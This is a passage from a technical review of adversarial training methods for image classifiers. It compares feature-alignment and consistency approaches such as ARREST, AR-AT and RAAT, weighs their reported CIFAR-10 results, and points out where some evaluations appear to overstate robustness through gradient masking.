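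$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{z'\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A}e^{z'\cdot z_a/\tau}} .$$

This is a supervised contrastive loss. The numerator pulls the attacked image towards its class, the denominator pushes it away from the others, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much the closest images dominate. With $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 1.45 for the cat at 50 degrees and 0.74 for the cat at 25 degrees. The lowest possible value with two clean cats in the batch is 0.69, so the contrastive loss still pulls slightly on the second cat, while the triplet loss has no effect on it.

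The attack used in training maximises this same loss. Because the loss compares attacked images only with clean ones, the attack can treat each image separately, which would not be possible with LFRC's penalty. After training the hidden layers this way, Park and colleagues train only the final linear layer, on adversarial examples.

Park and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 91.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.05% under AutoAttack. Both figures are high for a network of this size, but there are two reasons for caution. Accuracy under PGD rose with more attack steps, which is a sign of gradient masking. They also measured only 40.03% for TRADES under AutoAttack, whereas other groups measured 48% to 49% for the same architecture, so the 12-point lead over TRADES is probably much too large.

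A comparison with a stronger baseline is more informative. Park and colleagues added their loss to a TRADES recipe that uses a million synthetic images. Clean accuracy rose from 90.91% to 91.79%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly from 63.07% to 62.94%.

In their theory, an image's nearest neighbour always has the right label if the smallest distance between two classes exceeds the largest distance within any class. For clean test images, the new loss raised the smallest distance between classes from 1.5 under TRADES to 3.7, and lowered the largest distance within a class from 22.7 to 18.1. The first distance is still far smaller than the second, so the features do not meet this condition.

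### Pushing other classes away

In *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose two criteria for robust features. Alignment means that an image and its attacked copy have similar features, and exclusion means that images of different classes do not. They found that in adversarially trained networks, cosine similarity was mostly between 0.85 and 0.99 for an image and its attacked copy, and mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 for images of different classes, though some of those pairs exceeded 0.6.

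Their exclusion term works on probabilities. For a training image of a cat, they take an image of another class, say a dog, and attack it until the network leans towards "cat". If the network's top class $h$ is the same for both images, the loss is

$$\sqrt{\bar p_h(x)\,p_h(x_o)} ,$$

where $x$ is the cat, $x_o$ is the attacked dog, and the bar marks a value that training treats as constant. If the network gives "cat" 90% for the cat and 60% for the dog, the loss is 0.73, and training can lower it only by making the dog less cat-like. Zhou and colleagues hold the cat fixed because pushing it away from the dog could drive it into a third class.

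Adding the exclusion term to TRADES on ResNet-18 raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 48.40% to 54.18%, but accuracy under a Carlini and Wagner attack rose by only 2.3 points. Clean accuracy rose from 78.92% to 80.77%. Zhou and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for the exclusion term combined with their alignment step, which has its own problems.

### The neurons that matter for the class

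The alignment step is called reverse attention. The final linear layer has a weight $\omega_{i,k}$ for each feature $i$ and class $k$. Zhou and colleagues multiply each feature by its weight for the image's class and then classify the image again:

$$z_i'=z_i\,\omega_{i,y}\ \text{in training},\qquad z_i'=z_i\,\omega_{i,\hat y}\ \text{in use},$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\hat y$ is the network's own first prediction. A clean cat and its attacked copy receive the same weights as long as the network takes both for cats.

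With this step and the exclusion term added to standard adversarial training, accuracy was 85.10% on clean images, 89.03% under PGD and 59.15% under AutoAttack. A working attack should not improve accuracy, but the weighting can mislead an attack into doing so. Suppose a network has two features, and its weights for them are 1 and −0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 and 1 for "dog". A cat picture has features of 1 and 0.9, so "cat" leads by 0.15. The network then multiplies the features by the cat weights and classifies again, and "cat" leads by 2.18. To change the first prediction to "dog", an attacker should raise the second feature. Raising it to 1 reduces the first lead to zero but increases the final lead to 2.25. An attack that follows the final output therefore lowers the second feature, which moves the picture away from the boundary it needs to cross.

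The same effect can correct mistakes. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, raising the cat feature also increases the final lead of "dog", so an attack may raise that feature enough to change the first prediction to "cat".

Zhou and colleagues also added reverse attention to networks that were already trained, which raised accuracy under PGD by 18 to 31 points. Because the second prediction is almost always the same as the first, adding reverse attention can hardly have changed which perturbations fool the network. Gomes found that accuracy under FGSM tracks accuracy under AutoAttack in networks that don't mask their gradients. Here, accuracy was 87.00% under FGSM, nearly 28 points higher than under AutoAttack.

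When Zhou and colleagues included the first prediction in the attack's loss, PGD accuracy fell from 89.03% to 54.43%. Accuracy under standard AutoAttack was 59.15%, so that attack also overstated the network's robustness. Under an AutoAttack adapted in the same way, the defence was more accurate than TRADES by 0.74 points on WideResNet-28-10 and 1.20 points on WideResNet-34-10.

Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, apply a similar weighting to individual neurons. Earlier methods had adjusted whole feature maps. One of these, *CIFS* (2021), criticised its predecessor for never showing that the maps it suppressed were the ones it meant to suppress. Kuang and colleagues wanted a numerical measure of how far an attack changes which neurons are active. They count a feature map as active if its average value is at least $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of the highest average in that layer. If $S$ is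 the set of active maps for the clean image and $S'$ the set for the attacked one, the overlap ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|} .$$

If five maps are active before the attack and six after it, with four in common, the ratio of shared maps to all active maps is 4/7, or 0.57. Adversarial training nearly doubled this ratio for two of the CIFAR-10 classes examined.

Their defence, fine-grained activation alignment, does not optimise this ratio. It adds modules near the end of the network, each with its own linear classifier. A module multiplies every neuron, at every position in every map, by that classifier's weight for the true or predicted class. With $\Gamma$ modules, the loss is

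$$L(\theta,x',y)+\frac{\lambda}{\Gamma}\sum_{\gamma=1}^{\Gamma}L_\gamma(x',y),$$

where $L_\gamma$ is the cross-entropy of module $\gamma$. No term compares the attacked image with its clean original. Any agreement between their neurons has to come indirectly, from the shared class weights.

Kuang and colleagues report 86.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.68% under AutoAttack for ResNet-18, but their other results undermine the second figure:

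| Attack on the aligned network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.19% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the final output alone | 92.34% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the second module alone | 92.75% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the first module alone | 40.92% |
| Averaged PGD, 100 steps, on the first module alone | 38.48% |

The pattern fits the two-feature example. Only the first module makes its prediction before any weighting, so only its gradients point towards the real boundary. Plain adversarial training kept 42.75% accuracy under the 100-step attack, which suggests that the modules made the network slightly less robust. The AutoAttack test also looks faulty, because it gave the plain network 56.20%, more than either figure Kuang and colleagues report for it under 20-step PGD (45.50% and 54.50%).

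### An easier version of the image

TRADES and similar methods train a network to make its output for an attacked image match its output for the clean original. If the network misclassifies the original, this trains it to repeat the mistake. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) replaces the original with an inverse adversarial example, an image altered within a small budget to *lower* the loss. The network classifies this version more confidently and is correct more often, so it makes a better target for the attacked copy.

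*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports a drawback of such targets. Heat maps of the image regions that most affected the class score showed that, as the inverse perturbation grew stronger, a network trained on these targets paid more attention to the background, but attended to the foreground no better than a network given ordinary adversarial training. The network seemed to be learning to recognise objects by their surroundings, such as sheep by the grass around them.

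The foreground in this measurement was defined as the regions that already had high activation for the class, so the result shows only that attention moves away from its usual regions, which may not match the object's outline. In a second experiment, stronger targets also caused overfitting. Raising the inverse budget from 4 to 12 grey levels increased AutoAttack accuracy on training images from 61.45% to 65.28% but lowered it on test images from 52.07% to 50.85%. Reliance on backgrounds could explain this, but so could other kinds of memorisation.

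The proposed correction subtracts the background's contribution. Let $z^+$ be the logits for the inverse adversarial example and $z_B$ the logits when the network sees only its background. The attacked image's logits $z'$ then have a corrected target:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^+-z_B)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z')\big).$$

Suppose the logits for "sheep", "cow" and "ship" are 6, 3 and 0 for the whole picture, and 3, 1 and 0 for the grass alone. Subtracting the grass logits leaves 3, 2 and 0, which lowers the target probability for "sheep" from 95% to 71%. The lower target discourages the network from becoming very confident when the grass accounts for much of the "sheep" logit.

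A further term rewards the part of $z^+$ that is at right angles to $z_B$:

$$-\left\|z^+-\frac{z^+\cdot z_B}{\|z_B\|^2}\,z_B\right\|_p .$$

Larger logits always reduce this term, so it has no lower bound and depends on the other losses to restrain it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which keeps both parts of the method, also treats the orthogonality term as a regulariser that cannot be used alone.

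On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, the corrected method had 83.95% clean accuracy and 53.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.94% and 52.17% for training on uncorrected inverse targets. The gain under AutoAttack was about half the 1.83-point gain under 10-step PGD. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.52 points and clean accuracy by 3.26. An epoch took about 1% longer.

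The correction may work partly because it softens the target, as it does in the sheep example. Label smoothing also softens targets, and Pang and colleagues gained robustness from it alone. A control that softened the targets equally without using the background would separate this effect from that of the background.

### An outside model

All of these targets come from the network being trained, so they contain only what it has already learned. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) takes its targets from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. To do this well, the model has to recognise what a noisy picture shows. A simple classifier built on its features was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinarily trained network, but far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

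The method gives the frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy $x_t$ of the clean image, along with its label, and takes the features $h^{D}$ from a middle layer. The classifier's features $h$ for the attacked image pass through a small extra network $r$, and training maximises the cosine similarity between the two:

$$L_{\mathrm{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(r(h(x')),\,h^{D}(x_t)\big),\qquad \lambda=1.2 .$$

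Here $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss. The diffusion model and the extra network are needed only during training, so the finished classifier is no slower. Unlike in LFRC, the target is frozen, so training cannot make it worse.

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.62% to 89.18%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 55.27% to 57.71%. Huang and colleagues report a spread of only 0.2 points for the AutoAttack result. Their largest network, a vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images, went from 94.35% to 95.13% on clean images and from 71.31% to 72.03% under AutoAttack.

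To test whether any outside target would help, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then used its features as the target. With a million synthetic images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.62% for this target, 63.35% for no target and 64.09% for the diffusion target, so a poorly chosen target can lower accuracy. They also adversarially trained the diffusion model's own encoder as a classifier, without synthetic images. It reached 55.76% under AutoAttack, about two points less than using that encoder as a target.

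### Freedom and gains

The triplet loss lets an attacked image lie anywhere that is closer to its own class than to the others by the margin. The contrastive loss is stricter because it pulls every attacked image of a cat towards all the clean images of cats. Unlike LFRC, neither loss requires an image of a cat to keep its position relative to the other cat images. The overlap ratio doesn't measure how strongly a map responds once it passes the threshold, or where in the image it responds.

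Debiased logit alignment constrains only the output probabilities, so it leaves the features as free as TRADES does. The diffusion target also leaves the classifier's features considerable freedom, because the extra network can rearrange them and ignore some. They only need to contain enough information for the network to reconstruct the direction of the diffusion features.

The next table compares results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Each row has its own baseline, so only the gains are comparable:

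| Method | Network | Clean, without and with | AutoAttack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial feature alignment, 1 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.91%, 91.79% | 63.07%, 62.94% |
| Exclusion and reverse attention, adapted attack | WideResNet-28-10 | – | 51.11%, 51.85% |
| Debiased logit alignment, compared with uncorrected targets | WideResNet-28-10 | 82.94%, 83.95% | 52.17%, 53.10% |
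| Diffusion alignment, no synthetic images | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62%, 89.18% | 55.27%, 57.71% |
| Diffusion alignment, 20 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44%, 93.17% | 67.31%, 67.86% |

The diffusion target gives the largest gain even though it constrains the features only loosely. What the network can learn from a target seems to matter more than how closely it must match it. The smaller gain with synthetic images fits this explanation, because the same diffusion model generated those images and the network had already learned from them. However, the two networks also differ in size and training time, so the smaller gain may have other causes. On a vision transformer trained with the same 20 million images, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.27 points, so diffusion features can still help when a network is trained on synthetic data.

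## Does forced agreement cost accuracy on ordinary images?

Adding LFRC to standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about a point, while TRAIN and the diffusion target raised it by roughly 5 to 6 points. One reason feature matching gives such different results is that a network can easily make its clean and attacked features agree by no longer using any feature that an attack can change.

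### Agreement by knowing less

Suppose a ten-class network relies on two cues, shape and texture. Shape is clear in 80% of images. In those images it always indicates the right class, and no permitted attack can change it. Texture indicates the right class in 95% of images, but an attack can make it indicate any other class. The network adds 2 to the logit of the class that shape indicates and 1 to the logit of the class that texture indicates. On clean images, it is right whenever shape is clear and 95% of the time otherwise, so its overall accuracy is 99%. Under attack, it is right only on the 80% of images where shape is clear, because shape adds more to the logit than texture does.

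Training can also penalise the squared difference between clean and attacked logits. The attack moves one unit from one class's logit to another's, so this penalty is 2 on every picture, including those the network still classifies correctly. A network that ignores texture has no penalty, but it has to guess when shape is unclear, and those guesses are right one time in ten. Its accuracy is 82% with or without an attack. Perfect agreement therefore lowers clean accuracy by 17 points and raises robust accuracy by 2 points.

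The label loss on attacked images also discourages fragile cues, but mainly where they cause mistakes. An agreement penalty discourages them everywhere.

Something similar happens in real networks. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with label losses on clean and attacked images and a plain penalty on the distance between their features. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features reached 0.9985, but the classes overlapped more in feature space than under their own method, AR-AT. Accuracy was 82.9% on clean images and 46.5% under AutoAttack. AR-AT had a lower similarity, 0.945, but higher accuracy, at 87.8% and 49.0% respectively. Standard adversarial training, which has no agreement penalty, already had a similarity of 0.942, so AR-AT hardly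 changes the amount of agreement, and its benefit probably comes from something else.

### Staying close to an ordinary network

An ordinary network already has the features that clean accuracy depends on. ARREST, from Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, therefore starts from one. It trains a network on clean images for 100 epochs, freezes a copy, and fine-tunes the original on attacked images for another 20. During fine-tuning the loss is

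$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\left(1-\frac{|h(x')\cdot h_s(x)|}{\|h(x')\|\,\|h_s(x)\|}\right),\qquad \lambda=50,$$

where $h$ gives the last hidden features of the network in training and $h_s$ those of the frozen copy. The penalty pulls the attacked features towards good clean ones and can't make the target worse.

ARREST also compares the features of each clean image with those from the frozen copy. If the angle between them exceeds 30 degrees, it replaces the attack on that image with random noise of up to 8 grey levels. Suzuki and colleagues call this noisy replay and use it only for the first ten epochs of fine-tuning. When they replayed the clean image without noise, robustness did not improve at all. A larger permitted angle gives more robustness and less clean accuracy.

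The following table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy before the slash and AutoAttack accuracy after it:

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.53% / 0% | 95.37% / 0% |
| Standard adversarial | 84.71% / 44.19% | 87.14% / 44.04% |
| Fine-tuning only | 84.08% / 45.36% | 87.54% / 48.74% |
| With feature penalty | 85.11% / 46.01% | 88.52% / 50.20% |
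| With noisy replay | 85.52% / 45.29% | 88.94% / 48.63% |
| With both (ARREST) | 86.63% / 46.14% | 90.24% / 50.20% |

Starting from an ordinary network by itself does little to improve clean accuracy. The feature penalty adds about 1 point and noisy replay about 1.4, and combining them gives roughly the sum of the two gains. Matching features also worked better than matching logits. With logit matching, the wide network reached 87.45% on clean images, no better than with fine-tuning alone. But the logit penalty used a weight from an earlier paper, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

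Suzuki and colleagues attribute these gains to how well each version preserves the ordinary network's features. On clean test images, the cosine similarity to those features was 0.255 after standard adversarial training, 0.753 after fine-tuning alone and 0.901 for ARREST. The 0.255 is weak evidence of damage to the features, because two ordinary networks with different starting weights would probably also score low. Nothing makes a given feature map respond to the same pattern in both. Similarity is also a poor guide to accuracy among the fine-tuned versions, since noisy replay raised similarity by only 0.011 and the feature penalty raised it by 0.141, yet replay improved clean accuracy more.

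ARREST appears to beat standard adversarial training on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, but the baseline for the wide network is weak. Compared with a similar network in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that used the same weight decay, ARREST is about 4 points more accurate on clean images and 2 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is still 5 points below the ordinary network's, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off persists. Extra training images reduce the drop in clean accuracy. With them, ARREST reached 93.17% on clean images and 55.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 91.62% and 54.81% for an earlier method that used the same images.

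### Pulling in one direction

Waseda and colleagues wanted the same protection without a second network. In a single network, an ordinary distance penalty acts on both sets of features at once. Let $z$ be the clean features, $z'$ the attacked ones, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (for "stop-gradient") an instruction to treat a value as constant when computing gradients. For the purpose of training, the penalty then splits into two halves:

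$$D(z',z)\;\to\;\tfrac12\,D\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)+\tfrac12\,D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big).$$

A two-way consistency penalty repairs the attacked features but also pulls the clean features towards the damaged ones. AR-AT keeps only the part that repairs the attacked features. LFRC's penalty also pulls both ways, so holding its clean matrix constant might help.

Their evidence comes from comparing the gradient of the agreement penalty with the gradient of the label losses. If the two point in opposing directions, which they call a gradient conflict, a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. With the two-way penalty, the similarity between the gradients stayed near zero, and over 40% of the parameters were in conflict. Two unrelated gradients would conflict on about half of the parameters by chance, so these figures are less serious than they may seem. The stronger evidence is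 that training with only the right half of the penalty produced strong conflict, while training with only the left half largely removed it.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient reduced the conflict between gradients, raising their similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell slightly and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Waseda and colleagues attribute both drops to batch normalisation.

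### Separate normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the batch, and keeps running averages of both for use after training. If a feature averages 1 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1.5, which is wrong for both. The stop-gradient makes this worse because it weakens the penalty, so clean and attacked features drift further apart.

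AR-AT therefore gives clean images their own normalisation layers during training and shares all other weights between clean and attacked images. After training, it discards the clean-image layers and passes every image through the layers used for attacked images, so nobody has to know in advance whether an image is clean.

The table shows clean and AutoAttack accuracy for each combination, before AR-AT's remaining parts:

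| Dataset and network | Neither | Stop-gradient | Split normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93% / 46.50% | 82.47% / 45.21% | 84.35% / 47.96% | 85.51% / 49.30% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.25% / 41.17% | 86.60% / 42.04% | 87.13% / 47.31% | 88.27% / 47.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23% / 19.66% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 67.04% / 22.25% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 61.70% / 20.72% | 61.82% / 19.76% | 62.72% / 24.32% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

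Split normalisation provides most of the robustness gain, improving accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 to 6.1 points. Adding the stop-gradient then mainly improves clean accuracy, by just over 1 point on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on CIFAR-100. Protecting the clean features may matter more with a hundred classes because the model must make more fine distinctions.

Waseda and colleagues also tested a trained AR-AT network with the normalisation layers meant for clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Both versions use the same filters, so the fragile information is still available to the robust network's filters, and the normalisation layers largely determine whether it reaches the output. Robust training therefore seems to lose some clean accuracy because it suppresses useful features rather than because it fails to learn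 them.

### The predictor and the final results

The last main part of AR-AT is a predictor, a small two-layer network for reproducing the clean features from the attacked ones. The penalty applies to the predictor's output, so the attacked features need only contain enough information to recover the clean features. The diffusion target used an extra network similarly. Waseda and colleagues see the predictor as a stabiliser, because attacked features change as the attack changes, and found that it made the gradients smaller. It raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another. Accuracy under AutoAttack did not change in the comparison that included that test.

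The complete method applies the penalty at several points in the last stage of the network and gives more weight to the attacked images as clean accuracy improves. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, it reached 90.89% clean accuracy and 50.77% under AutoAttack over five runs, close to ARREST. Averaging the network's weights lowered clean accuracy to 90.06% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.03%. Training took 15% longer than standard adversarial training, compared with 51% longer for TRADES.

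AR-AT's gain in clean accuracy is easier to judge against methods that are about equally robust. With its training budget raised to 9 grey levels, Waseda and colleagues' AR-AT reached 89.83% on clean images and 52.60% under AutoAttack. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and a training budget of 5 reached 87.76% and 52.63%. LBGAT, in which a robust network copies the logits of an ordinary one that trains alongside it, reached 88.28% and 52.49%. AR-AT's advantage in clean accuracy is thus about 1.6 to 2 points, considerably smaller than its lead over the weaker baselines.

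The same changes help when the penalty is on the outputs. Waseda and colleagues built a version of TRADES with a stop-gradient, split normalisation and a label loss on attacked images. It raised clean accuracy on ResNet-18 from 81.25% to 85.62% and left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged at about 48.5%. Without the stop-gradient, clean accuracy was 82.13%, and without split normalisation it was 80.90%. Much of the drop in clean accuracy under TRADES therefore comes from how it enforces agreement.

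This could also explain why ARREST and LBGAT succeed. Both use a separate ordinary network with its own normalisation layers, and in ARREST no gradient from the penalty reaches that network. The explanation may not apply to vision transformers, which usually use layer normalisation. This computes statistics separately for each image, so those of clean and attacked images don't mix, and split normalisation may have nothing to correct.

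### Should the target stay still?

ARREST and AR-AT change how a network reaches agreement, but both still aim for agreement. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object to that aim in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Suppose a blurry picture has a 70% true probability of being a cat, and a slightly altered copy has a 60% probability. The right label is "cat" for both, but the usual robust error requires the network to answer 70% for both, so a network that gave the true probability for every picture would count as imperfect.

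Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares the network with the truth at the same point:

$$\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot\,|\,x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big),$$

where $p_d$ is the true distribution of labels and $p_\theta$ the network's. Nobody knows $p_d$ for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues worked with bounds. If a true distance replaces the KL divergence, the two errors differ by at most a constant $C$, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering the usual error is therefore useful at first, but pushing it below $C$ makes the network smoother than the truth and forces the self-consistent error up again.

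In practice, Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a squared difference. For TRADES on ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%, averaged over five runs. The new loss still uses a fixed target, so the gain is better evidence that a gentler penalty helps than that a moving target does. They also note that some trade-off remains when training data are limited.

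Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, looked for signs of too much agreement by measuring how far perturbations moved the logits of CIFAR-10 test images. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the logits of misclassified images moved further than those of correctly classified images. In an adversarially trained network tested with PGD, they moved less. The two tests differ in the perturbation as well as the training, so training alone may not explain the reversal. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network has over-learned the images it misclassifies, so that it treats their perturbations as noise and gets no useful signal for placing the decision boundary.

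Differences in margin may explain the finding more simply. An image whose correct class leads by 0.5 can fail after a small shift, while one whose correct class leads by 5 can survive a large shift. Many failures will then have small shifts, even if reducing the shift makes every image safer. The failures also include images that the network got wrong before any attack, about a third of the total if this network was like the baseline. The finding does show that further reducing the shift may be an inefficient way to save images that fail after small shifts.

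### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, developed this into a general target. Predictions should stay the same within the budget, but hidden features should change along with the input. For a clean image $x$, its attacked copy $x'=x+\Delta$, every layer $\xi$ and every fraction $\mu$ between 0 and 1, they require

$$h_\xi(x+\mu\Delta)-h_\xi(x)=\mu\,\big(h_\xi(x')-h_\xi(x)\big).$$

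If the full attack lowers a feature from 3 to 1, a quarter of the attack should lower it to 2.5. This would rule out the uneven loss surface in the ALP example, where the margin dipped, recovered and then fell.

The condition restricts only how straight the path is, so the path can be any length. A network whose features never change satisfies it, because both sides are zero. The linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights also satisfies it, although an attack can shift its score by 443. Robust Alignment therefore neither requires features to move nor prevents them from moving too far, and robustness still has to come from the label loss on attacked images.

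Wang and colleagues' motivating experiment concerned images near the decision boundary, which they defined as correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8 grey levels, can push across. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and either weakened the training attack on these images to that level or removed it. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other correctly classified images instead greatly reduced robustness.

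Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learns nothing useful from full-strength perturbations near the boundary. The images may also be too hard to defend. A network that fails on a picture at 0.8 grey levels is a long way from defending it at 8, so giving up on that picture sacrifices little robustness. Either explanation supports their advice to train on such images with a weaker attack.

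Their method, RAAT, combines this with an interpolation loss. It makes two random variants of a training image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, for example by cropping and flipping, and attacks both to get $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$. It then blends the attacked variants and penalises

$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big),\;\lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)\Big),$$

where $f$ gives the network's predictions and $\lambda$ sets the blend. If the network gives "cat" 90% for one clean variant and 70% for the other, the target for an equal blend of their attacked versions is 80%.

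This loss differs from the definition because it constrains predictions rather than every layer, and because it follows a path between two variants of an image rather than from a clean image to its attacked copy. When $\lambda=1$, it reduces to $\ell(f(\dot x'),f(\dot x))$, an ordinary penalty for disagreement between clean and attacked outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss penalises the network's second and higher derivatives, so it penalises curvature but not slope. Their proof takes the limit as the attack budget shrinks to zero.

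The next table compares RAAT with standard adversarial training and with the consistency method of Tack and colleagues, which also uses two attacked variants. Each entry gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial | Consistency | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
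| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

On average, RAAT improves on standard adversarial training by 0.8 points on clean images and 0.9 under AutoAttack. Compared with the consistency method, its accuracy is 0.4 points higher under AutoAttack and 0.1 points lower on clean images. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method that averages weights, raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

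Wang and Liu had earlier tried a loss much closer to the definition. It splits the path from a clean image to its attacked copy at the midpoint and penalises any difference between the logit changes over the two halves. Combined with standard adversarial training on ResNet-18, it gave 83.20% clean accuracy and 48.00% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as RAAT. On CIFAR-100 it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and barely changed AutoAttack accuracy.

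### Where the two views meet

As mathematics, the two positions are compatible, since a network with perfect agreement also meets the definition of Robust Alignment. The methods also act in different places:

| Method | What the penalty constrains | Images that get a weaker training attack |
|---|---|---|
| ARREST | Last hidden features | Those whose clean features have drifted too far |
| AR-AT | Features in the last stage, through a predictor | None |
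| RAAT | Output predictions | Those close to a boundary |

The two methods that train features to agree between clean and adversarial inputs still allow some difference. AR-AT compares only the direction of the feature vector after averaging over positions, so the vector's length and the positions where features are active can change freely. The method whose designers want features to differ does not constrain them directly.

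Results from ARREST and RAAT suggest that using full-strength attacks on every training image lowers clean accuracy unnecessarily, although the two methods' rules may select different images. Adding noisy replay to ARREST's feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points on ResNet-18 and 1.7 on the wide network, without lowering AutoAttack accuracy on either. In RAAT, weakening the attack on some images likewise caused almost no loss of robustness.

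Any real conflict between agreement and accuracy would be in the last layers. Cianfarani and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks change the relations among features mainly there, where ARREST and AR-AT also pull the features together. The plain penalty produced near-perfect agreement but worse results on both clean and attacked images, which supports Wang and colleagues' warning. But AR-AT's results are evidence against the idea that pulling features together is itself the mistake. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT is 4.1 points more accurate than RAAT on clean images and 1.1 points more accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it is 9 points more accurate on clean images but 2.3 points less robust.

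These figures come from separate papers with different training settings, and Wang and colleagues do not compare RAAT with ARREST or AR-AT. A fairer test would train AR-AT with Wang and Liu's halfway penalty on the last hidden features. If clean accuracy rose without the features moving further than before, the straightness of the path would itself matter. If it rose only when the features moved further, one-way agreement would still be discarding something useful.

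## Which of these results hold up against stronger attacks?

Most of the accuracies so far were measured by the people who designed the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis proved ineffective, in *AutoAdvExBench*. In such re-tests, networks trained on strong multi-step attacks have usually lost only a few points of accuracy, while defences that arrange the features of clean images and never train on an attack have often lost all of it.

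### Separating the classes on clean images

In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests, 13 networks lost more than 10 percentage points of robust accuracy, and eight of those lost more than 30. Several of the defences they tested work on features.

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) confines the hidden features of each class to a separate region, as far as possible from the other classes. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss (MMC), from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), fixes one point in feature space for each class. Training pulls each image's features towards its class's point, and the network picks the class whose point is nearest. In their basic form, both methods train only on clean images. Feature Scattering, by contrast, trains on attacked images. It makes them by pushing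 the features of a whole batch away from those of the clean batch.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for these three and for the triplet loss of Mao and colleagues:

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
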